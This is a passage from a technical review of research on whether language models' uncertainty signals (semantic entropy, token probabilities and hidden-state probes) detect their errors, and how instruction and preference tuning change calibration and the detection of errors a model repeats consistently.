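Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this kind of calibration in more than 650 experiments on base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt, for both base and tuned models, contained five solved examples. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. For the factual questions, another language model extracted a short answer from any full sentence, then grouped the answers by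 meaning.

Nearly all the base checkpoints were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. This held for full sentences as well as for single words or phrases. Varied wording is therefore not a problem if the grouping method puts answers with the same meaning together. This suggests that the near-maximum entropy of Liu's Qwen base checkpoint was partly due to how the answers were grouped.

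Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the pre-training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose a model assigns its top answer a probability of 70 per cent on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the 70 to 60, and scaling up the other answers to match, would cut the average loss by about 0.02. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pre-training has already made every improvement that is easy to learn.

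The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. That is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation, and base checkpoints did become poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning on maths problems. The full argument is still a conjecture because the team proved only weaker versions of some steps. If it is right, the hidden state at the end of a question should already contain information about how much the answers will vary, which a semantic entropy probe at that position is meant to detect.

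The argument for expecting calibration after pre-training also covers supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning or reinforcement learning, which have other objectives. The researchers compared three checkpoints descended from Mistral-7B and found that the one trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. Liu found few questions on which all the sampled answers agreed in a DPO checkpoint of the same family, so agreement between samples can stop matching accuracy well before it becomes total.

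The abstract claims more than the experiments show. It says that reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration, while the body says that post-training can break it and that many, but not all, tuned models were miscalibrated. Most of the tuned models were the developers' finished versions, so only the Mistral comparison separates preference tuning from supervised fine-tuning. Most of the miscalibrated models were overconfident, but tuned models that wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K were underconfident.

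Nakkiran and colleagues also name TruthfulQA as a likely exception. Their argument applies only to questions that resemble the training data, where the usual answer is as likely to be right as its frequency suggests. Even before preference tuning, a model could confidently repeat one of TruthfulQA's misconceptions.

Moore and colleagues tested whether calibration gets worse after tuning. They compared 15 base checkpoints from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, to the developers' instruct versions. They computed uncertainty from next-token probabilities, for instance as the entropy over the answer options A to D, rather than from repeated samples. They also tested whether models and people were uncertain about the same questions. For one dataset of 421 general-knowledge questions, they measured human uncertainty as the entropy of older adults' recorded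 answers.

On the multiple-choice version of these questions, the models' uncertainty had a weak to moderate positive correlation with human uncertainty. The correlation was generally lower in the tuned versions on nearly every score, and many scores were also less well calibrated after tuning. The probability of the chosen option was well calibrated in most models but misleading in the instruct versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. When models wrote their answers instead, their uncertainty barely correlated with human response times, and tuning improved calibration on some scores. Sampling-based detectors work on written answers, so the declines on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about them.

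Moore and colleagues also trained a linear regression for each layer to predict human uncertainty from the hidden state at the last token of each multiple-choice question. In Gemma 2 9B, the best layer reached a correlation of about 0.6 with the entropy of people's answers, compared with 0.32 for the best score based on output probabilities. Part of this gap may arise because only the regressions were fitted to human data. Because the target was how much people disagreed, a regression could also succeed by recognising obscure topics. The result shows that hidden states contain information about which questions divide people, but not that they can be used to detect when the model is wrong.

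### Ranking errors before and after tuning

In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured how well uncertainty scores rank answers by quality, but they scored single answers, not disagreement between samples. They varied the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing each next token, and used only rules that give the same answer every time. They scored each answer by its probability or its token entropy, then measured how fast average quality rose as they discarded the most uncertain answers, on a scale where a perfect ordering scores 100.

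The question-answering test used TriviaQA, with answer probability as the score and the most likely token chosen at each step. The DPO-trained Zephyr-7B scored 64.9 and an RLHF-trained Llama-3-8B only 20.8, so two preference-tuned models can differ greatly. Contrastive search, which discourages repetition, did best on average across the preference-tuned models, but on TriviaQA it raised Zephyr's score only to 65.2 and lowered Llama's to 16.9. The best strategy sometimes changed between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The comparison of stages begins with a supervised checkpoint, so it can't show whether a base checkpoint ranked errors better.

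Among these studies, only Tomov and colleagues report how well semantic entropy ranks questions for both checkpoints in a pair. They drew 30 short answers per question and grouped them with an entailment model. They measured ranking by *concordance*, the chance that, of two questions, the one where the model gives the correct answer less probability also gets the score indicating a higher risk of error. Concordance resembles an AUROC but doesn't use right and wrong labels. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, where they assume each question has a single correct answer. The last two columns are for a score based only on the probability of the model's most likely answer.

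| Model | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, instruct | Answer probability, base | Answer probability, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Disagreement between samples was clearly informative in all three base checkpoints. In Gemma and Qwen, it lost much of its value after tuning, and the loss was about three to five times as large as the loss for answer probability. This would be expected if the samples had become too alike to compare, which is how Tomov and colleagues explain the drop. They report that on two other question sets, the entropy of the instruct models was zero for most questions. In Llama, however, semantic entropy ranked questions slightly better after tuning.

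The size of the drop is uncertain for two reasons. The team used each model's default sampling settings, which can differ between base and instruct versions, and stricter settings make answers more alike even if the model is unchanged. The prompts also differed, since the instruct models received a one-line instruction instead of the four examples. Separately, the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because "instruct" covers the developers' whole pipeline.

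Concordance also makes semantic entropy look better than an ordinary AUROC would. If a model spreads its answers evenly over four meanings, the correct one can't have more than 25 per cent, so high entropy guarantees a low probability for the correct answer. Semantic entropy also scores higher on concordance for ranking a question with 60 per cent correct samples as more suspect than one with 90 per cent, although the most common answer is right on both. For the base checkpoint of Gemma, the team also report an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting questions where the correct answer has a probability of one half or less. That is closer to a measure of how well wrong answers are detected, but they give no equivalent for the instruct version.

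The signal was much weaker on questions with several correct answers, even before tuning. Tomov and colleagues built two sets of such questions, with 468 and 2,553 questions, and estimated how common each correct answer should be from how often Wikipedia states it. They tested whether semantic entropy could identify the questions where the model's answers departed furthest from that distribution. The base checkpoints scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on the smaller set and between 0.61 and 0.67 on the larger one. Disagreement is ambiguous on such questions because three different answers may all be correct.

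Some TruthfulQA questions, such as the one about watermelon seeds, also allow several correct answers. The strong base results on TriviaQA therefore may not carry over to TruthfulQA, where Liu measured the loss of variety, and disagreement between samples may have been only weakly informative there even before tuning. On short questions with a single correct answer, disagreement was informative in the base checkpoints, and two of the three models tested lost much of that signal after tuning.

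## Probes on errors that the model repeats in every sample

A probe can make up for the loss of disagreement between samples only if it detects the wrong answers that a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compared detectors on *self-consistent errors*, wrong answers whose meaning stays the same across samples, and *inconsistent errors*, whose meaning changes. Their probes ranked self-consistent errors well above chance, while semantic entropy did no better than guessing. However, they selected wrong answers for agreement between samples but apparently didn't do the same for right answers, which complicates the comparison.

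### The two test sets

For each question, the researchers took the model's *greedy* answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token. They had Llama-3.1-70B mark it against a reference answer and dropped refusals. They checked 300 of the marks by hand and disagreed with one. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if an entailment model found that all 16 answers entailed one another, and as inconsistent otherwise.

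A temperature of 0.5 makes repetition more likely because it squares each next-token probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, it draws them 94 and 6 per cent of the time at this setting. The chance that fifteen draws all give the more likely token is then about 40 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent at temperature 1, which Liu used. Under Liu's settings, the model would therefore vary its answers to some of the questions that produced these self-consistent errors.

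Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of crowdsourced science questions. For each model and dataset, they built one set whose only wrong answers were self-consistent errors and another whose only wrong answers were inconsistent ones. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and, for training, the same number of right ones, so a probe's lower score on one set can't be due to having fewer training examples.

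They tested four detectors:

- **Semantic entropy**, from ten samples at temperature 0.5.
- **Sequence probability**, the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
- **P(True)**, which shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the option "True" as the score.
- **A probe**, here a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of logistic regression. It takes the hidden state of the last token, at whichever layer did best on validation data.

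### Scores on the two kinds of error

The table gives the range and mean AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Mean | Inconsistent errors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.46 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.88 |
| Sequence probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.56 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89 |
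| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors nearly as well as the probes did, but it was useless on self-consistent errors. There, the scores of probes trained on the same dataset fell by only about 0.10 on average. These probes beat P(True), the best of the other detectors on average, in all eight combinations, and probes trained on the other dataset beat it in seven.

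Each of these probes was trained only on the kind of error it was tested on. In practice, a developer would more likely train one probe on all the available errors. Tan and colleagues don't report how well such a probe detects self-consistent errors, so their figures show only how well a dedicated probe can detect them from the hidden states.

They attribute the loss of 0.10 to the model's own hidden states, which they suggest don't contain enough information to detect self-consistent errors. The loss could also have another cause. On the inconsistent set, disagreement between samples predicts errors well, as the 0.88 for semantic entropy shows. A hidden state can contain information about how uncertain the model is, so a probe trained on that set can use uncertainty along with anything else that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On the self-consistent set, uncertainty no longer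 helps identify errors, so the probe's score could fall even if the hidden states contain just as much other information about correctness.

Other work offers some support for each view. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on real associations with the subject of a question from errors that don't. Detectors did significantly worse on the first kind, which suggests that the internal states behind some wrong answers closely resemble those behind right ones. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge and found high certainty in 9 to 43 per cent of them. In such errors, the hidden states may still contain a trace of the right answer.

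### Whether the right answers were unanimous too

Tan and colleagues describe drawing the 15 extra samples only for wrong answers, and they mention no similar filter for right ones in the main text or appendix. The self-consistent test set therefore probably combines wrong answers that never vary with right answers that sometimes do. In such a set, high consistency is a sign of error, so a probe could score above 0.5 by learning to flag answers about which the model seems certain, even if it had no information about truth.

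The same imbalance would explain why semantic entropy often scored below chance. If all the right answers were unanimous as well, its AUROC would be 0.5. Suppose instead that every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero but only a share u of the right answers does. Pairs in which both are zero count as ties, and the detector gets every other pair wrong because it rates the varied right answer as more suspect:

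AUROC = u × ½ + (1 − u) × 0 = u / 2

The score of 0.36 for Mistral on SciQ would then mean that about 73 per cent of its right answers were unanimous. In the other five combinations that scored below 0.5, the share would be between 88 and 96 per cent.

This also allows a rough estimate of how much the probes could have gained from the imbalance. In the worst case, a probe ranks every varied right answer correctly just by recognising that the model was uncertain. If q is its AUROC against the unanimous right answers alone, its overall AUROC is

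A = (1 − u) × 1 + u × q

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the probes separated unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones. For Mistral on SciQ, the probe trained on the same dataset had an overall score of 0.77, so q is 0.69. For the other five combinations, q is between 0.77 and 0.85. For probes trained on the other dataset, all six values are between 0.66 and 0.76.

The estimate also assumes that the reported semantic entropy is the discrete kind. Tan and colleagues cite both the discrete and the original version, and the original can differ between questions whose samples all agree. A further assumption is that when a question's 15 samples match, the samples used to compute its entropy match too. That can't always be true, because two of the eight combinations scored above 0.5, which the formula does not allow. If some errors varied the second time, u would be lower and the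 probes could have gained more from the imbalance.

The direct remedy is to draw the same number of samples for right and wrong answers and keep only the answers, right or wrong, that every sample repeats. A probe could then no longer improve its score by telling unanimous answers from varied ones.

In *The Detectability Gap*, A. Darshan and colleagues (2026) also found that sampling failed to detect repeated errors, but they used the same one-sided selection. They drew three answers per question from four tuned models on three sets of factual questions, then separated the errors where at least two answers matched from those where all three differed. When they compared each group with all the right answers, disagreement scored 0.34 to 0.55 on the repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on the others. They acknowledge that this is partly circular, since they sorted the errors by agreement and then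 scored them by agreement.

Two of their models are diffusion models, which write by filling in masked tokens over many steps. For these, the team also trained a detector on how the answer tokens settled during a single run, including the model's confidence before and after. It scored 0.60 to 0.79 on the repeated errors. A single run can therefore contain a signal of error even when the runs all agree, although this detector used no hidden states and the right answers were again unfiltered.

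### A test with unanimous answers on both sides

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, applied the missing filter to numerical questions about company accounts. Tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each wrote out their reasoning and ended with a number. For every wrong answer and a random sample of the right ones, Wang drew eight further answers at temperature 0.7 and counted the question as unanimous if all eight final numbers matched the greedy answer.

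The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states at two-thirds of the model's depth, averaged over all the tokens the model wrote. Wang trained it on varied and unanimous answers together, then measured its AUROC on the unanimous ones separately. A second probe used only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table compares both probes with the best single score based on output probabilities, either P(True) or a token-probability score.

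| Dataset and model | Unanimous wrong answers | Best output score | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 861 | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 74 | 0.629 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
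| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

On FinQA, the probe over the answer led by 0.13 to 0.15 in all three models, with confidence intervals well above zero. On TAT-QA, there were too few wrong answers to establish a lead, and two of the three intervals included zero.

The margin by which these scores exceed 0.5 overstates how much the probes relied on what the model had learned. Wang also trained a probe on hidden states from a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had learned nothing, and it still reached 0.625. That probe must have used surface features of the text, such as length or vocabulary. The FinQA probes scored between 0.08 and 0.14 above that figure. The comparison is approximate because the random-weights test used a pilot set of 800 questions that was not limited to unanimous ones. Tan and colleagues report no such control, so some of their probes' success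 could also come from surface features.

Most of the FinQA advantage was present before the model wrote anything. A probe at that point can only recognise questions the model tends to get wrong. This limits the probe less on unanimous questions, because the model almost always gives the same answer to them, so predicting that it will fail the question is nearly the same as predicting that the answer is wrong.

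Refusals made up 4 to 10 per cent of the unanimous wrong FinQA answers, and removing them changed the probes' lead by about 0.01, so the probes did not succeed just by flagging refusals. Their lead was largest when the model had found the right figures but combined them wrongly, or had the sign of the answer wrong. When the figures were combined wrongly, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.74, while a classifier trained on all the output scores scored 0.50 to 0.56.

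Wang's results also bear on why Tan and colleagues' probes lost accuracy on self-consistent errors. On FinQA, the probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.06 lower on unanimous answers than on all answers. For Qwen and Gemma, it was higher on unanimous answers than on varied ones. If repeated errors were inherently harder to detect from hidden states, it should have been lower on unanimous answers than on varied ones. But the two studies' tasks differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive. Wang's models worked through calculations from a document in the prompt, while Tan and colleagues' models answered from memory.

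The closest evidence on answers from memory that includes both right and wrong answers at zero entropy comes from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026). They plotted semantic entropy against a correctness probe's output for the tuned Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. Many right and wrong answers had zero entropy, but the probe's outputs for them varied widely and often gave the wrong ones a higher risk. They report no AUROC for this group, so we can't tell from the plot how well the probe separated right answers from wrong ones.

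The same gap exists for TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which Liu measured the loss of variety. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on this benchmark, and attributes semantic entropy's low score to misconceptions that models state confidently. These scores combine questions on which the sampled answers all agree with questions on which they vary.

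### Adding a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call a *cross-model probe*. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the first model's answer without generating anything. They train another probe on the verifier's hidden states and combine the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) · s_own + λ · s_verifier

The weight λ is the value between 0 and 1 that works best on validation data. Qwen2.5-14B was the verifier for the other three models, and Llama-3.1-70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5-14B. On self-consistent errors, the combination raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained on the same dataset, bringing the mean to 0.86. For probes trained on the other dataset, it raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10, bringing the mean to 0.83.

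The team also tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, where the model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Chosen λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the largest verifiers, the original model's hidden states added little or nothing. At a λ of 1.00, the combined score does not include them. These gains probably come mainly from using a model with more scientific knowledge, and only slightly from combining two views of the answer.

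The small verifiers hadn't written the answers and had less than half as many parameters as the model that had, yet their probes scored within about 0.01 of that model's own probe. Much of the information that probes use to detect self-consistent errors is therefore available to any language model that processes the question and the answer, not just to the model that made the errors. Some of it may come from surface features of the text.

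Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, probe only an outside model, one that did not generate the response. They write that they know of no earlier work that does this, although the verifier's probe in Tan and colleagues' study already did. Their probes scored 0.879 to 0.894 at detecting statements that a supplied text does not support, on 2,700 responses from six generators. A model can do this by comparing two texts, so the scores provide little evidence about errors in what a model learned in training.

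Tan and colleagues justify using the second model by noting that different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. But the larger model is likely to answer many of those questions correctly, and the researchers don't say how much overlap to expect by chance.

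*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's wrong answers with those of three Claude models on 46 difficult multiple-choice science questions. On questions that both GPT-4.1 and the Claude model got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 significantly more often than chance. For Claude Opus 4.7, the excess was not significant (p = 0.07). The samples behind these shared errors mostly agreed with one another. This exploratory test is small, but it suggests that a second model can share some of the errors that the first model repeats most consistently. A probe on the second model's hidden states might then miss those errors too.

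### Model size and tuning

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine instruct models from the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama series (1 to 70 billion). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Sampling-based detectors may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that better models make.

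The study includes no base checkpoints, so it can't show whether tuning caused the self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes but test neither.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five pairs of base and instruct models on 22,267 factual questions. They looked for wrong greedy answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Each base model produced between 38 and 104 such errors, and each instruct model between 560 and 2,061. When the team resampled such errors at temperature 0.7, 68 per cent persisted in the instruct version of Mistral-7B and 72 per cent in that of Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1, the figures fell to 44 and 50 per cent. They also report that semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones.

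Their tables disagree, however, on whether tuning raised or lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy. One shows it falling from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent, while a breakdown by dataset implies that it rose from about 36 to 48 per cent. Both tables show confident errors changing in the same direction, but the exact figures are unreliable.

Huang and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes to separate 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident wrong ones. At the deepest of the four layers tested, the AUROC was 0.81 for a checkpoint labelled "Mistral-7B Base" and 0.80 after ten rounds of DPO. The label is doubtful, because the team counted only 97 confident errors from the base checkpoint on the whole question set, far short of 2,000. Elsewhere in the same DPO experiment, "base" refers to a starting checkpoint with 1,615 confident errors, and the matching first-round results show that this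 was the instruct version. The probe scores therefore probably compare an already tuned model with the same model after further preference tuning, rather than a base model with a preference-tuned one. If so, the extra tuning barely changed how well a probe could separate the model's confident errors from its confident right answers.

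## Probes on the base and instruct versions of the same models

Measuring how tuning affects probes requires training one on a base checkpoint and another on its tuned version. Huang and colleagues probably compared two tuned checkpoints instead. In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained correctness probes on the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using ten datasets. The probes did about as well after tuning as before, and often better. However, the team scored them only on whole question sets, not separately on questions where all the sampled answers agreed.

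### Which token the probe reads

The team probed the models' greedy, free-form answers. A typical reply names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut, then adds a remark about the city. For all but one dataset, a program marked a reply right if the correct answer came before any wrong alternative. The team left out refusals and fitted a logistic regression, with up to 10,000 training questions per dataset and as many test questions.

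Each reply has a hidden state for every layer and token, so the team trained probes across all of them to find where correctness was easiest to predict. In the instruct version of Mistral-7B, the AUROC was already high just after the question. It fell as the reply began, peaked at the tokens that spell out the answer ("Hartford"), and partly recovered towards the end. Probes on the middle and later layers usually worked best.

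Orgad and colleagues call the tokens at the peak *exact answer tokens*, meaning those that would change whether the reply is right if someone altered them. On TriviaQA, the position of the hidden state made a large difference to the AUROC:

| Position | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama base | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
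| Last token of the exact answer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Tuning lowered the Mistral probe's score by 0.12 at the last token of the reply but did not lower it at the answer itself. This is probably because a hidden state mainly serves to predict what comes next, and by the end of a remark about the city, whether "Hartford" was right matters little for that prediction. At the end of the question, the model has not yet written an answer.

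To find the exact answer in a reply to an open question, a program first searches for the reference answer. If the reference answer isn't there, the instruct version of Mistral-7B gets up to five attempts to copy out the answer the reply gives, and the team dropped questions on which this failed. Most right answers are therefore located by string matching, and wrong ones by a language model. If the two procedures tend to select different kinds of token, a probe could partly learn which procedure chose its token, and the team reports no test for this. The probes at the end of the question can't use that difference, and they still scored 0.73 to 0.77.

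### Scores before and after tuning

The next table compares the probe at the last exact answer token with a score that needs no training, the lowest probability the model gave to any token of the exact answer. Each cell shows the AUROC for the base version, then for the instruct version.

| Dataset and task | Mistral, probe | Mistral, lowest probability | Llama, probe | Llama, lowest probability |
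|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.79 |
| HotpotQA (facts that must be combined) | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Movies (who played a role) | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
| HotpotQA with documents supplied | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with a page supplied | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
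| Winobias (pronouns and gender stereotypes) | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.53 → 0.62 |
| Winogrande (pronouns and common sense) | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.52 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.78 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.49 → 0.57 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.59 |
| Math (word problems) | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.78 → 0.86 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.88 → 0.74 |

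The probe scored higher on the instruct version in 15 of the 20 comparisons and never scored more than 0.04 lower. Its average over the ten datasets rose from 0.83 to 0.87 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.86 for Llama. The average score for the lowest token probability barely changed.

On TriviaQA, the lowest token probability detected the base models' errors as well as the probe did, or slightly better. On the instruct models, the probe did better, reaching 0.85 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best score computed from logits. Orgad and colleagues write in their main text that the probe consistently beats every other method. That is true of the instruct results they show there, but their appendix contains exceptions, including TriviaQA on base Mistral.

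The same shift appears on all three datasets that test facts recalled from memory (TriviaQA, HotpotQA without documents, and Movies). The probe's average lead over the lowest token probability grew from 0.02 to 0.09 in Mistral and from 0.04 to 0.08 in Llama. The lead also grew in all six comparisons when measured against the best of the 14 output-based scores in each case. Tuning may make the model's probabilities less useful by pushing them towards the maximum, where they differ little between questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger instruct models often have confidence values near 1, but the two models compared here are small.

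Part of the loss comes from which tokens are scored. When the lowest token probability in a whole TriviaQA reply was used to detect errors, its score fell from 0.82 in the base version of Mistral to 0.59 in the instruct version, and from 0.79 to 0.67 in Llama. Using only the tokens of the exact answer reduced the loss from 0.23 to 0.11 in Mistral and from 0.12 to 0.03 in Llama. Liu averaged token entropy over the whole generated answer, so the score of 0.603 on unanimous questions may understate how well the model's probabilities can detect errors.

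The same gap between hidden states and output appears in a quite different task. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 in d′, a measure that is 0 when a model cannot tell the classes apart. When the task was instead to judge negated statements, post-training improved the answers of several base models, although probes could already decode the truth almost perfectly.

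### Different answers and different errors

A probe's AUROC can stay steady between the base and instruct versions even if tuning changed the information about errors. Each checkpoint generated its own answers, which the team marked separately, and the two versions received different prompts, so the two probes had different errors to detect. Tuning might remove some errors that are easy to detect and add others that are equally easy, leaving the score unchanged even though the hidden states changed considerably.

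The problem is worst on the maths questions. In a later experiment with the same models, accuracy on these rose after tuning from 25 to 55 per cent in Mistral and from 30 to 89 per cent in Llama, so the tuned Llama had few errors left to detect. TriviaQA gives the fairest comparison, since accuracy stayed at 63 per cent in Mistral and rose only from 66 to 69 per cent in Llama, though the two versions of each model may still have failed on different questions.

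As before, the instruct models have been through the developers' whole pipeline, so the comparison can't show that preference tuning caused any of these changes. Orgad and colleagues also specify version 0.2 of Mistral's instruct model but give no version for the base model, so the two may not be an exact pair.

They tested no sampling-based detector either, but their accuracy figures are weak evidence that tuning made the sampled answers more alike. On TriviaQA, a random sample from base Mistral was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the greedy answer. For the instruct version, the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. In Llama, the gap shrank from 8 points to 2. There would be no gap if every sample repeated the greedy answer, though other patterns of sampling could also close it. The figures come from the same checkpoints on which the probe did no worse after tuning.

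### Types of error across 30 samples

To see whether hidden states also reveal how a model fails, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions into types based on those answers. They then trained a separate probe to distinguish each type from the others, using the hidden states of the greedy answer. The table gives the rule for each type and the AUROC of its probe.

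| Type | Rule, out of 30 samples | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama base | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | at least half are refusals | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Consistently correct | at least half are right | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Consistently incorrect | at least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Two competing answers | right and wrong answers at least 5 times each, with counts no more than 5 apart | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
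| Many answers | more than 10 different answers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The types can overlap. A question with 15 identical wrong answers and 11 other answers counts as both "consistently incorrect" and "many answers". Together, the types cover 96 per cent of the errors that Mistral's instruct version made on TriviaQA.

"Consistently incorrect" was the hardest type to recognise in all four checkpoints, though slightly easier after tuning. The probe had to separate these answers from every other kind of error as well as from right answers, so the difficulty doesn't mean it could barely tell them from right ones. They resemble right answers in how firmly the model gives them and other errors in being wrong, so neither feature alone would single them out. On Winobias, where each question offers only two professions, recognising this type is close to recognising a wrong answer, and the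 probes scored 0.83 and 0.79 on the base versions and 0.88 and 0.90 on the instruct versions.

The rule is also much looser than the one Tan and colleagues used for self-consistent errors, since it requires the same wrong answer in 15 of 30 samples rather than the same meaning in all 16. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral's instruct version answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. The type also includes much less consistent errors, such as one on a question about a London Monopoly board, where the model gave the same wrong street 17 times and the right one three times.

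### Letting the probe choose an answer

Orgad and colleagues next used the correctness probe to choose the sample, out of 30, that it scored as most likely to be right. They compared this with the greedy answer, a random sample and a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of right answers on TriviaQA, overall and for "consistently incorrect" questions on which at least one sample was right.

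| Questions | Checkpoint | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Mistral base | 63 | 54 | 65 | 62 |
| All | Mistral instruct | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| All | Llama base | 66 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| All | Llama instruct | 69 | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| Consistently incorrect | Mistral base | 3 | 20 | 0 | 27 |
| Consistently incorrect | Mistral instruct | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Consistently incorrect | Llama base | 6 | 18 | 0 | 35 |
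| Consistently incorrect | Llama instruct | 12 | 22 | 0 | 43 |

A majority vote always fails on these questions, which the model consistently answers incorrectly, because the most common answer is wrong. The probe often found the right answer, and did so more often after tuning. Over all questions, it beat the majority vote only on the instruct versions. It also did worse than the vote on some questions. Where Mistral's instruct version was mostly right, the vote chose the correct answer 99 per cent of the time and the probe 89 per cent.

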